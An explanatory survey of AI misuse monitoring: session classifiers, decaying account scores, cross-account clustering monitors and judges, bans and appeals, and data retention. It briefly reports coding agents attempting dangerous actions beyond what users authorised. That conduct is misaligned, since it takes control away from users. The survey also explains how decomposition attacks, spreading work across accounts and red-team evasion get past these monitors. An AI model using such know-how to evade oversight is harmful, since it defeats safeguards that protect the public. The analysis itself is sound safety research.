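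The method adds only 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, because the agent's model has already computed the numbers the method uses. It needs a separate direction for each model. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it. The tests covered open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

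### Session monitoring in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of a session monitor in a product. Before the agent takes a risky action, such as running a shell command, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far and decides whether to allow the action. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. Including them also made the classifier worse at spotting agents that had exceeded their instructions.

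Auto mode also counts blocked actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors were independent, a session with only harmless actions would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions on average.

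Session memory can make a monitor too lenient as well as too suspicious. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous without the user's authorisation. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something in the session for permission. For example, it took a user's request to clean up a code submission as permission to overwrite the shared history.

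In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans and published a comparison with human approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Auto mode's steady rate looks better than the collapse Yang and colleagues found, perhaps because auto mode reads a much shorter version of the session. But the test used clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

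### A new session starts from zero

The main objection to session records is that they end with the session. In the CUSUM example, the sum reached 0.65 because all five steps belonged to one run. If each step had come in its own session, the sum would have started from zero every time and never risen above 0.2. Auto mode's count of twenty blocked actions also applies per session.

A monitor that reads only the current session sees earlier work only if the user or the agent brings it into that session. Supporters of single-session records can argue that this often happens in harmful projects too, because an agent that continues last week's work has to load its notes and files, and the monitor may find them. But many tasks need very little from earlier sessions. An agent writing a series of fake hotel reviews, for example, needs only the hotel's name for each one.

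The same gap can appear within a single job if an agent delegates parts of it to other agents, each with its own transcript. To a monitor inside the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews everything the second agent did before the result goes back. This works because one program runs both agents and can connect their transcripts. Pramod and colleagues point out that when a harmful goal is spread over several transcripts, a monitor that reads them one at a time has the same limitation as one that reads single messages, so the argument for remembering a whole session also supports looking across sessions. No such program connects sessions that a user opens on different days, so a provider has to link them by an identifier, most simply the account.

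## Keeping a history for each account

A provider that keeps a history for each account can judge a session in light of what the same customer did in earlier weeks or months. Supporters of this approach treat repetition as evidence. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used LLMs at each stage of applying for jobs under false identities, from cover letters to interview answers. A cover letter looks the same whether the applicant is real or invented, but an account that prepares interview answers for a dozen applicants with different names probably isn't being used for an ordinary job search.

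A history also makes milder responses possible. Instead of refusing a doubtful request, the provider can allow it, record it and step in if similar requests follow.

### From a session score to a ban

An account monitor can build on a session monitor. When a session ends, the session monitor writes its suspicion score and the date to the account's record. The account monitor adds the score to a running total, which shrinks as time passes, and compares the total with a series of thresholds. Passing the lowest might trigger a warning, and passing the next might restrict the account, for example by removing its riskiest features. Above a third threshold, a person reviews the account and decides whether to ban it. The customer can then appeal.

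One simple way to shrink the total is exponential decay, in which it halves over a fixed period h, the half-life:

A_n = A_(n−1) · 2^(−Δt/h) + x_n

Here x_n is the score of the latest event and Δt is the time since the previous event. The following example uses invented numbers. An event with a score of 0.5 occurs every seven days, and the provider acts when the total passes 1.2.

| Day | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
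|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total with a 7-day half-life | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Total with a 30-day half-life | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.29 | 1.59 | 1.86 |

With a seven-day half-life, the total halves between weekly events, and each event adds 0.5. The total approaches 0.5/(1 − ½) = 1.0 and never reaches the threshold, even if the events go on for years. With a 30-day half-life, the total keeps about 85% of its value each week and passes the threshold at the third event.

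The half-life therefore determines which patterns the provider lets pass. With a short half-life, the provider still catches a burst, since three such events in one day would bring the total to about 1.5 under either setting, but it lets a steady weekly pattern pass. With a long one, it catches the weekly pattern, but false alarms against honest users also add up. Suppose a security tester's work sets off a false alarm of 0.5 every three weeks. With a seven-day half-life, the tester's total never exceeds 0.6. With a 30-day half-life, it passes 1.2 at the sixth alarm, fifteen weeks after the first. Persistence may be a sign of bad intent, but some people repeat the same activity every few weeks as part of their job.

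Heavy use causes a similar problem. The firm that sells fake hotel reviews ran forty sessions in three weeks. If each scored 0.1, the total would reach about 1.7 with a seven-day half-life. An honest customer who ran as many sessions with the same scores would reach the same total. The CUSUM rule for sessions avoids this by subtracting an allowance for ordinary work. An account monitor can do the same, but an allowance of 0.1 per session would also hide the fake hotel reviews.

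### A test of per-user monitoring

Brown and colleagues tested whether a user's history helps a monitor detect decomposition. Their defender is a provider with the usual safeguards that can also link all of a user's queries to one stable account, even across sessions. It keeps some past queries and responses and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse, but it must leave most honest users undisturbed.

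The test needed questions that a careful model would refuse and that a weak model couldn't answer by itself. The researchers started from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its questions to be more harmful. They then applied three filters. Three strong models had to agree on the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it was correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models had to refuse the question. Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. Fifty biology questions passed all three filters. The paper gives the number of original candidates as both 4,800 and 7,500, so about 1% or fewer passed.

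Splitting the questions reduced refusals, as in the 2025 workshop study. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the 50 questions when asked directly, but 48% of the smaller questions that a weak model had split them into.

To measure detection, the researchers counted pieces of the refused questions as harmful and pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which leading models answer freely, as harmless. The harmless users in the test therefore asked about much the same science as the harmful ones. In real traffic, most people ask about unrelated topics, so a monitor can more easily tell them from harmful users.

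Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged one prompt at a time and did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same kind of attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

They then tried two kinds of user history. The first kept only the most recent queries, fewer than a hundred. It worked well when a large share of a user's queries were harmful, but it lost older evidence as new queries came in. The second kept up to 30 of the prompts that had scored as most suspicious, regardless of age, and a model read these and labelled the user harmful or harmless. The users' full histories ranged from 10 to 400 prompts. The second kind raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Both models date from 2024, and since the larger one gained more from the history, a current model would probably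 do better still.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms. The next table shows each monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) at 90% recall.

| Harmful share of a harmful user's prompts | Precision, one prompt at a time | Precision, stored suspicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
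| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Even with the history, between 81% and 87% of flags were wrong. The paper labels these percentages "FPR", but that term usually means the share of harmless users who are flagged.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the history "dramatically outperforms" the check on single prompts. Part of the gap arises because the first column counts prompts and the second counts users. Harmful prompts become rarer further down the table, so precision in the first column has to fall, but the share of users who are harmful need not change. The last row is also hard to interpret as detection. If harmful users send 1 harmful prompt in 4,000, about 90% of them would have none in a history of 400 prompts. Unless those users had much longer histories, the monitor probably reached 90% recall by flagging nearly everyone.

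The gain in AUC is better evidence that a history helps. The results don't support banning people automatically based on such a monitor, especially since harmful users are probably much rarer in real traffic than in the test. The researchers report that false positives rose significantly for every classifier when harmful prompts made up a small share of the history. They also assume that a harmful user stays with one account, because opening new ones takes money and effort.

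### How providers act on an account's record

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes graduated responses to risky account activity for the company's first model rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Accounts that reach set thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber risk get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. OpenAI also looks for escalation over time, such as repeated attempts to combine several software exploits. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw its access to the most dangerous capabilities, or suspend or ban it. It can also prompt the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted people more freedom.

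A high-risk rating based on an account's history can also change which requests the model accepts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for cyber requests and switches it on for accounts it considers riskier. The model then refuses most dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) that it would normally accept.

Judging an account by its history is profiling, and it can reinforce its own mistakes. An account under closer monitoring will probably collect more flags than an identical unwatched one. If those flags count towards its score, one early error makes the next more likely. Defenders can reply that the alternative is to apply the strict boundary to everyone, which would burden honest users far more. That reply is stronger if old scores decay and a person checks the record before the provider takes severe action.

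API customers face similar steps. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic exceeds the thresholds for suspicious cyber activity can temporarily lose access to the model. One user's activity can get the whole organisation cut off if the customer doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user. If it does, OpenAI may restrict only that user, after warnings and human review. Customers who believe OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for access back before a seven-day period ends. The thresholds also apply to customers with zero data retention, so an account can have a history of suspicious activity even when OpenAI keeps none of its prompts.

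Besides warning users and closing accounts, Anthropic can withdraw a single feature. Before it released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it added an option to disable that tool for accounts showing signs of misuse. It also looks for sudden spikes in an account's activity. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises companies that build on Claude to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, and to have staff review those with high violation rates.

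Security researchers have particular reason to worry about account scores, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. OpenAI accepts that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate research, and its system card calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". A researcher who expects to lose an account may avoid a useful experiment, and the provider's figures don't count experiments avoided for this reason.

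OpenAI addresses the problem of misleading records through trusted access. With its normal safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which security staff use to confirm that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. Individuals have to verify their identity to qualify, so those with a misleading record must give OpenAI more information about themselves. A student or hobbyist with no institution behind them may find it harder to get approval.

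### Appeals and what they measure

Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for other breaches of its terms, and for being opened from an unsupported location. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and users on individual plans can still export their data.

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). It received 36,000 appeals in that period and overturned 1,500 bans. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites the same edition for 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 succeeded. Bans rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the July edition (2026).

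In late 2025, about 3% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 850. Neither figure shows how often bans are wrong. Many people who lose an account wrongly may never appeal, someone who runs hundreds of spam accounts has little reason to, and Anthropic itself decides the appeals. The ban totals don't measure misuse either, because they include bans based on location and other breaches of the terms.

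No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence" unless they can attract public attention. It asks for a real review, a reason and a way back. Even if the provider restores an account, any mistaken scores left in its history keep the user close to the ban threshold, and one more false alarm may lead to another ban.

### Safety notes between conversations

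A provider can also use an account's history to change how a model responds to the user, without restricting the account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT can use in later conversations with the same user. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them in rare cases that involve suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

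If someone describes a violent grudge on Monday and asks on Thursday when a certain building is busiest, Thursday's conversation looks harmless on its own. A note about Monday's conversation lets ChatGPT withhold the detail, try to calm the person down or suggest where to find help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental-health experts helped it decide when to write a note, how much of the past to include and how long the note should influence answers, which plays the same role as the half-life of a score.

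In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the rate of safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases. Without the starting rates, it is unclear how often the model still fails. In everyday chats, testers showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

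Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because ChatGPT may rely on a mistaken note in several later conversations. For example, a note might record a novelist's murder scene as the novelist's own intention. Such a mistake does less harm than a mistaken ban, since the person mostly gets more cautious answers, but it is harder to notice and therefore to appeal.

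The notes also contain some of the most private things people tell a chatbot. Someone who knows that a remark about suicide will carry over into later conversations may decide not to make it, and so miss out on help. OpenAI's limits on the notes' purpose and duration partly address this concern. The company says the notes are not a general memory for personalising ChatGPT. It also says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety.

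### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The case concerns a chatbot rather than an agent, but it is the best-documented example of what a provider did with an account's record before a serious crime.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered both banning it and reporting it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it for breaking the usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a police referral. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do and that some urged the company's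 leaders to warn the authorities.

OpenAI had reasons for a high threshold for police referrals. The company said in a statement, reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that a referral discloses private conversations. Many people also write violent things that they never act on.

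OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring cases. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

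O'Leary also wrote that work on the new criteria began "several months" before her letter of 26 February. It therefore probably began before the attack, but it did not prompt OpenAI to re-examine the old case in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. A provider can do this only if it still has the messages, so supporters of long histories can argue that a decaying score is not enough.

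OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process after these changes. Staff read a flagged message together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. One case can't show whether the new threshold is right, because that also depends on how many people who posed no danger it will bring to the attention of the police.

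Canadian authorities are also examining how OpenAI handles personal information. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for its policies and for details of the attacker's interactions with its products. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review the order.

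The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising returning banned users had missed. O'Leary promised to improve the system and to prioritise the most dangerous offenders. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had a record worrying enough for a ban, but a monitor that files histories only by account could not have applied that record to the second account.

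## Comparing activity across many accounts

The attacker in Tumbler Ridge had two accounts, but organised groups can have thousands. Supporters of comparing accounts therefore argue that a monitor should look for campaigns, however many accounts each one involves.

The largest documented campaigns involve distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but doing this covertly with Claude breaks Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and it looked harmless until variations of it arrived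 tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Account histories can help detect some of these campaigns. In an operation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, some 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. That is roughly 800 per account, enough that a per-account limit could catch them. In another operation, which Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, 5,380 accounts relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, or fewer than six a day per account, about what an ordinary user might send. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together.

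Anthropic identified the companies in the cases it published in February mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. The cases are good evidence for comparing accounts, but they don't show that a monitor could have linked the accounts by reading their prompts.

### Sorting requests as they arrive

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues assumed that a harmful user uses only one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) drops this assumption. Its monitor groups requests by content, regardless of who sent them.

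The 2026 monitor sorts each request into a cluster on arrival, because sorting a day's conversations overnight would be too late to block any of them. It first gives the request a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would, and computes the request's embedding. It then compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, which is the average of the embeddings already in it. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly towards the new embedding. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.

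Each cluster has a buffer, a short list of its most suspicious excerpts with duplicates removed. When there is enough suspicious evidence for a new request or its cluster, the monitor calls a second model, the cross-account judge. The judge reads a summary of the cluster and the excerpts, each with its score and a session identifier. The judge is instructed to check whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. It returns a score and a decision to allow or block.

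Suppose a monitor for fake reviews has three clusters, with invented embeddings of two numbers each. A request for a review of the Harbour Hotel arrives with the embedding (2, 4) and a suspicion score of 0.3. A request can join a cluster if its embedding is within 1.5 of the cluster's centre, and the monitor calls the judge when the scores in a buffer total more than 1.

| Cluster | Centre | Distance from the new request | Buffer total before | Buffer total after |
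|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | (1, 4) | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Spreadsheet formulas | (5, 1) | 4.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Travel plans | (4, 5) | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The request joins the hotel-review cluster. If that cluster already contained four requests, its centre moves to (1.2, 4). Its buffer held excerpts from three accounts, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. The new excerpt raises the total above 1, so the monitor calls the judge. No single score was high enough to justify the call. If the new request had been a copy of one already in the buffer, the monitor would not have counted it, and the total would have stayed at 0.85. A later request at (8, 8) would be too far from every centre and would start a fourth cluster.

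### The cost of a request

The judge is the expensive part, because it is a language model that reads excerpts from many sessions. In simplified form, the average cost of a request is:

C = c_score + c_embed + M · c_compare + q · c_judge

Here c_score is the cost of the ordinary suspicion check, c_embed is the cost of computing the embedding, and c_compare is the cost of comparing the request with one of the M cluster centres. The share of requests that reach the judge is q, and c_judge is the cost of each judgement.

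Suppose the ordinary check takes 1 unit of compute, the embedding 0.1, each comparison 0.00001 and each judgement 50. If each request is compared with 10,000 clusters and 1% of requests go to the judge, the average request takes 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.7 units. If every request went to the judge, each would take 51.2 units.

The third term grows in proportion to the number of clusters. Comparing all 10,000 centres with each other every time would take about 50 million comparisons instead of 10,000. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that storage also grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

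The monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. The delays fell mainly on the few requests that had to wait for the judge. Those requests are more likely to come from people whose work looks suspicious, such as security testers, so the average would understate the delay they experience.

### Results in simulated traffic

For the harmful traffic, the team built a program in which one agent divides a security task among several others, each of which sees only its own part. They tested it on ten hard tasks from CyBench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into practice systems or analyse files to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the tasks alone, but up to 40% when it could give parts of the work to the stronger GPT-5.2.

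To test the monitor, the researchers mixed harmful conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. The table compares the monitor with a standard one, which judges one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
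| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows show the strongest result. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor had to disrupt about twice as many harmless conversations as the cross-account monitor. The cross-account monitor was also faster. In the same setting, its detection time by the paper's measure was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that this is early enough to flag misuse before its most harmful stages, though an agent can do a lot in 25 steps.

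In the paper's test, a standard monitor caught three-quarters of the campaigns when there was little harmless traffic, although the paper calls such monitors "structurally blind" to misuse that shows only across accounts. The test counts a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its requests, so even a monitor without memory gets many chances.

According to the paper, the advantage of comparing accounts shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. The table can't show this clearly because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. The advantage probably shrinks in part because more ordinary conversations end up near each campaign, making its requests stand out less. In real traffic, the harmful share is probably much smaller than 1 in 100. The method works best, according to the paper, when a provider can first filter out much of the harmless traffic.

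The monitor ran on a small model, and a stronger one would probably improve both versions. It might also reduce the difference between them, as a better model did in the session benchmark by Pramod and colleagues.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

The team then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The attackers could see how it had scored and grouped each request, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

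The monitor caught 82% of 644 sessions in which the attackers tried to mislead the cross-account judge. It also caught all 29 sessions that split a harmful task up within one conversation, although with so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 88%. These rates come from deliberate attacks by people who knew the system well, and they do not measure how often the monitor flags harmless users.

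The exercise led to two design changes. The first versions sometimes split a campaign across neighbouring clusters, so the monitor now assigns each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous excerpts also stayed in the buffers too long and caused many false positives. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the excerpts by how suspicious they are and gives the judge only the top few.

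The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), which surprised the researchers. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try variants in several sessions, sometimes under different user IDs, and the clusters group these variants. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but levelled off after a few thousand tokens. These results support keeping records across sessions, even for catching people who never meant to divide up a task.

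### When harmless people form a cluster

*When AI Enters the Arena* (Dunbar, 2026) describes an April 2026 capture-the-flag competition in which 20 students at Syracuse University could use ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. To a cross-account monitor, such an event looks like 20 accounts working on the same break-ins at the same time.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used a test policy that counts this kind of work as misuse, since their harmful campaigns were attempts to solve security challenges. Under its instructions, the judge should allow educational work and should not block a request merely because it mentions a capture-the-flag exercise. But it should block when several sessions together show a coherent attack, as the students' sessions would. The instructions describe the policy as deliberately conservative and able to block legitimate security work. A provider would presumably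 choose a more lenient policy, and the published detection rates might not hold under it.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a general form of this problem, called the benign-coordination barrier. A monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group in the same period. Harmless groups include hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software sending near-identical prompts from several accounts.

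The limit is easy to derive for a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor catches the campaign with probability D. It then also flags the harmless group with probability D, so it raises a false alarm in at least π · D of all weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then:

D ≤ α / π

If α is 1% and a matching class assignment occurs every fifth week, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. A better model doesn't help, because nothing in the requests distinguishes the two groups.

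Khilar added distillation campaigns run through 50 accounts to public chat logs and tested several detectors on them. In weeks held out for the final test, the three main detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at each account separately caught almost none. However, one of the detectors also flagged harmless teams that ran a standard maths test on the model from three or ten accounts. It did so in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real distillation.

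The campaign accounts also made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms acceptably low. Fifty campaign accounts would be only 0.05% of the total at a provider with 100,000 active accounts. The data came from consumer chats, and the detectors compared whole accounts over a week, so the figures don't apply directly to a monitor that reads agent sessions as they happen.

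Harmless coordination also changes over time. One of Khilar's measures of it roughly doubled between two periods of the same log. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), a study of Twitter, found that its classifier misclassified legitimate communities as influence operations, including when people were reacting to real-world events. A serious new software flaw could have a similar effect on an AI provider, as thousands of administrators ask how it works and whether their systems are vulnerable.

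A false alarm that comes from comparing accounts is harder to contest than one based on a person's own record. A novelist who loses an account over a murder scene can explain the novel, but a student blocked because of what 19 classmates asked may not know what to explain. The provider also can't show the student the evidence without revealing the classmates' conversations.

The harm also grows if the provider acts against the whole group. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to one financial technology firm and later restored them. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classifies the case as a false positive that cut employees off from their workflows and data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, the firm complained that it had received no explanation and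 could appeal only through a web form. The case illustrates how one mistaken decision about a group can disrupt a company's work, although nothing published about the case suggests that a clustering monitor caused the suspensions.

A cluster is safer as a starting point for an investigation. When one of Khilar's detectors flagged a group, 94% to 100% of the accounts in it belonged to the campaign, though the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Clustering can also help investigators who already know some of a campaign's accounts find more of them. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, another method found nearly all the rest, under favourable conditions that included knowing the campaign's size. Khilar recommends combining clusters with other evidence that links accounts, and having people review the alarms.

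### Grouping requests by purpose

A monitor that groups similar texts may put the parts of a divided task in different clusters, because the parts can look unlike each other. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve this without using information about who sent a request. They trained one encoder (a model that produces embeddings) to place parts of the same harmful goal close together, even when their wording has little in common. Used alone, this encoder would also group in requests from harmless people who ask about related topics. The system therefore uses a second encoder, which keeps its general-purpose embeddings, to check a request before treating it as part of an earlier suspicious group.

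The TwinGate dataset contains about 604,000 standalone harmless requests, 250,000 harmless goals divided into parts and 8,700 harmful goals divided in the same way. The same models divided the harmless and harmful goals, which kept the system from detecting harm by writing style. TwinGate had a recall above 76% and a false-positive rate below 0.2% on goals absent from its training data.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, is much less optimistic. It starts with a case in which three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. In one version, a single person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, three strangers each need one part for their own work. The provider receives exactly the same requests in both versions, so it can't tell them apart by analyzing the requests.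 Storing more requests doesn't help unless other evidence shows that the accounts belong together.

The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that 91 harmful tasks needed, and gave one monitor perfect information about which piece each request would provide. When it combined the requests of all users, the monitor could stop every harmful task, but only by refusing about 22% of the harmless requests. It refused no harmless requests when it kept a separate record for each account, but it then stopped none of the tasks that used a new account for each part.

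They also capped refusals at 1% for these closely matched requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones. Within these limits, TwinGate and an adaptation of the monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues blocked essentially nothing. TwinGate could block some requests within the first limit, but it then refused 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic, so its earlier result depended heavily on its own dataset.

The test was deliberately hard. Most harmful requests had many harmless counterparts asking for exactly the same thing, and it is unknown how common this is in real traffic. The adapted monitor also read single requests for code instead of agents' full transcripts, which contain more evidence of the user's intent. The result is therefore compatible with the original monitor's success in simulated traffic, but it gives less reason to expect that better embeddings alone will distinguish campaigns from crowds.

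### Separation between customers

Business customers normally expect a provider to keep their data separate from other customers' data. A cross-account monitor combines some of this data, because the judge's prompt may include excerpts from both a bank and its competitor. The judge returns only a score and a decision, so it doesn't pass one customer's text to another.

The decision itself can still reveal other users' activity. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examined image detectors like the one by Chen and colleagues, including some that pool queries from all users. If such a detector rejects an image because it resembles an earlier one, the sender can infer that somebody else had already submitted something similar. Keeping a separate history for each user avoids this leak but gives up protection against people with many accounts. The leak is probably smaller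 for agent monitors, because a refusal depends on accumulated evidence and the judge's decision rather than on one matching query.

Providers can limit how they pool activity across accounts. They could compare accounts only within one large customer, which would find a campaign among that company's end users but not one that runs through several companies. They could also store summaries instead of excerpts, as Anthropic's Clio does when it groups conversations by topic, though the judge would then have less detail to tell a class from a campaign. Some customers would refuse even limited pooling, and the monitor could then compare only the other customers' activity.

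## Letting the customer hold the record while the provider runs the checks

A bank may refuse to let a provider store its prompts, and the provider may refuse to supply its strongest model without a history to check. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed a compromise in which the customer stores the conversations, encrypted with keys it controls. Automated systems search them for patterns, and the provider's staff see only an alert.

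A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Supporters of customer-held records accept this, but they dispute that the provider has to keep the record. Under this arrangement, "zero data retention" (ZDR) means that the provider keeps no content, although a full record may exist elsewhere.

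### Thirty days on Anthropic's servers

In April 2026 Anthropic completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. On 9 June it began to require 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, as *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. The rule changed nothing for consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, so it mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). They could turn on storage for one part of their account and keep ZDR for the rest. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the record stays with the cloud company.

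Anthropic called this a conservative approach to a large increase in capability. It justified the approach by citing repeated rewording of a blocked prompt and long campaigns of espionage or extortion. Rewording is a weak argument for 30 days, because software can send hundreds of variants in an hour and a one-day record would reveal them. Campaigns that last for weeks are a better argument, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that period should be 30 days.

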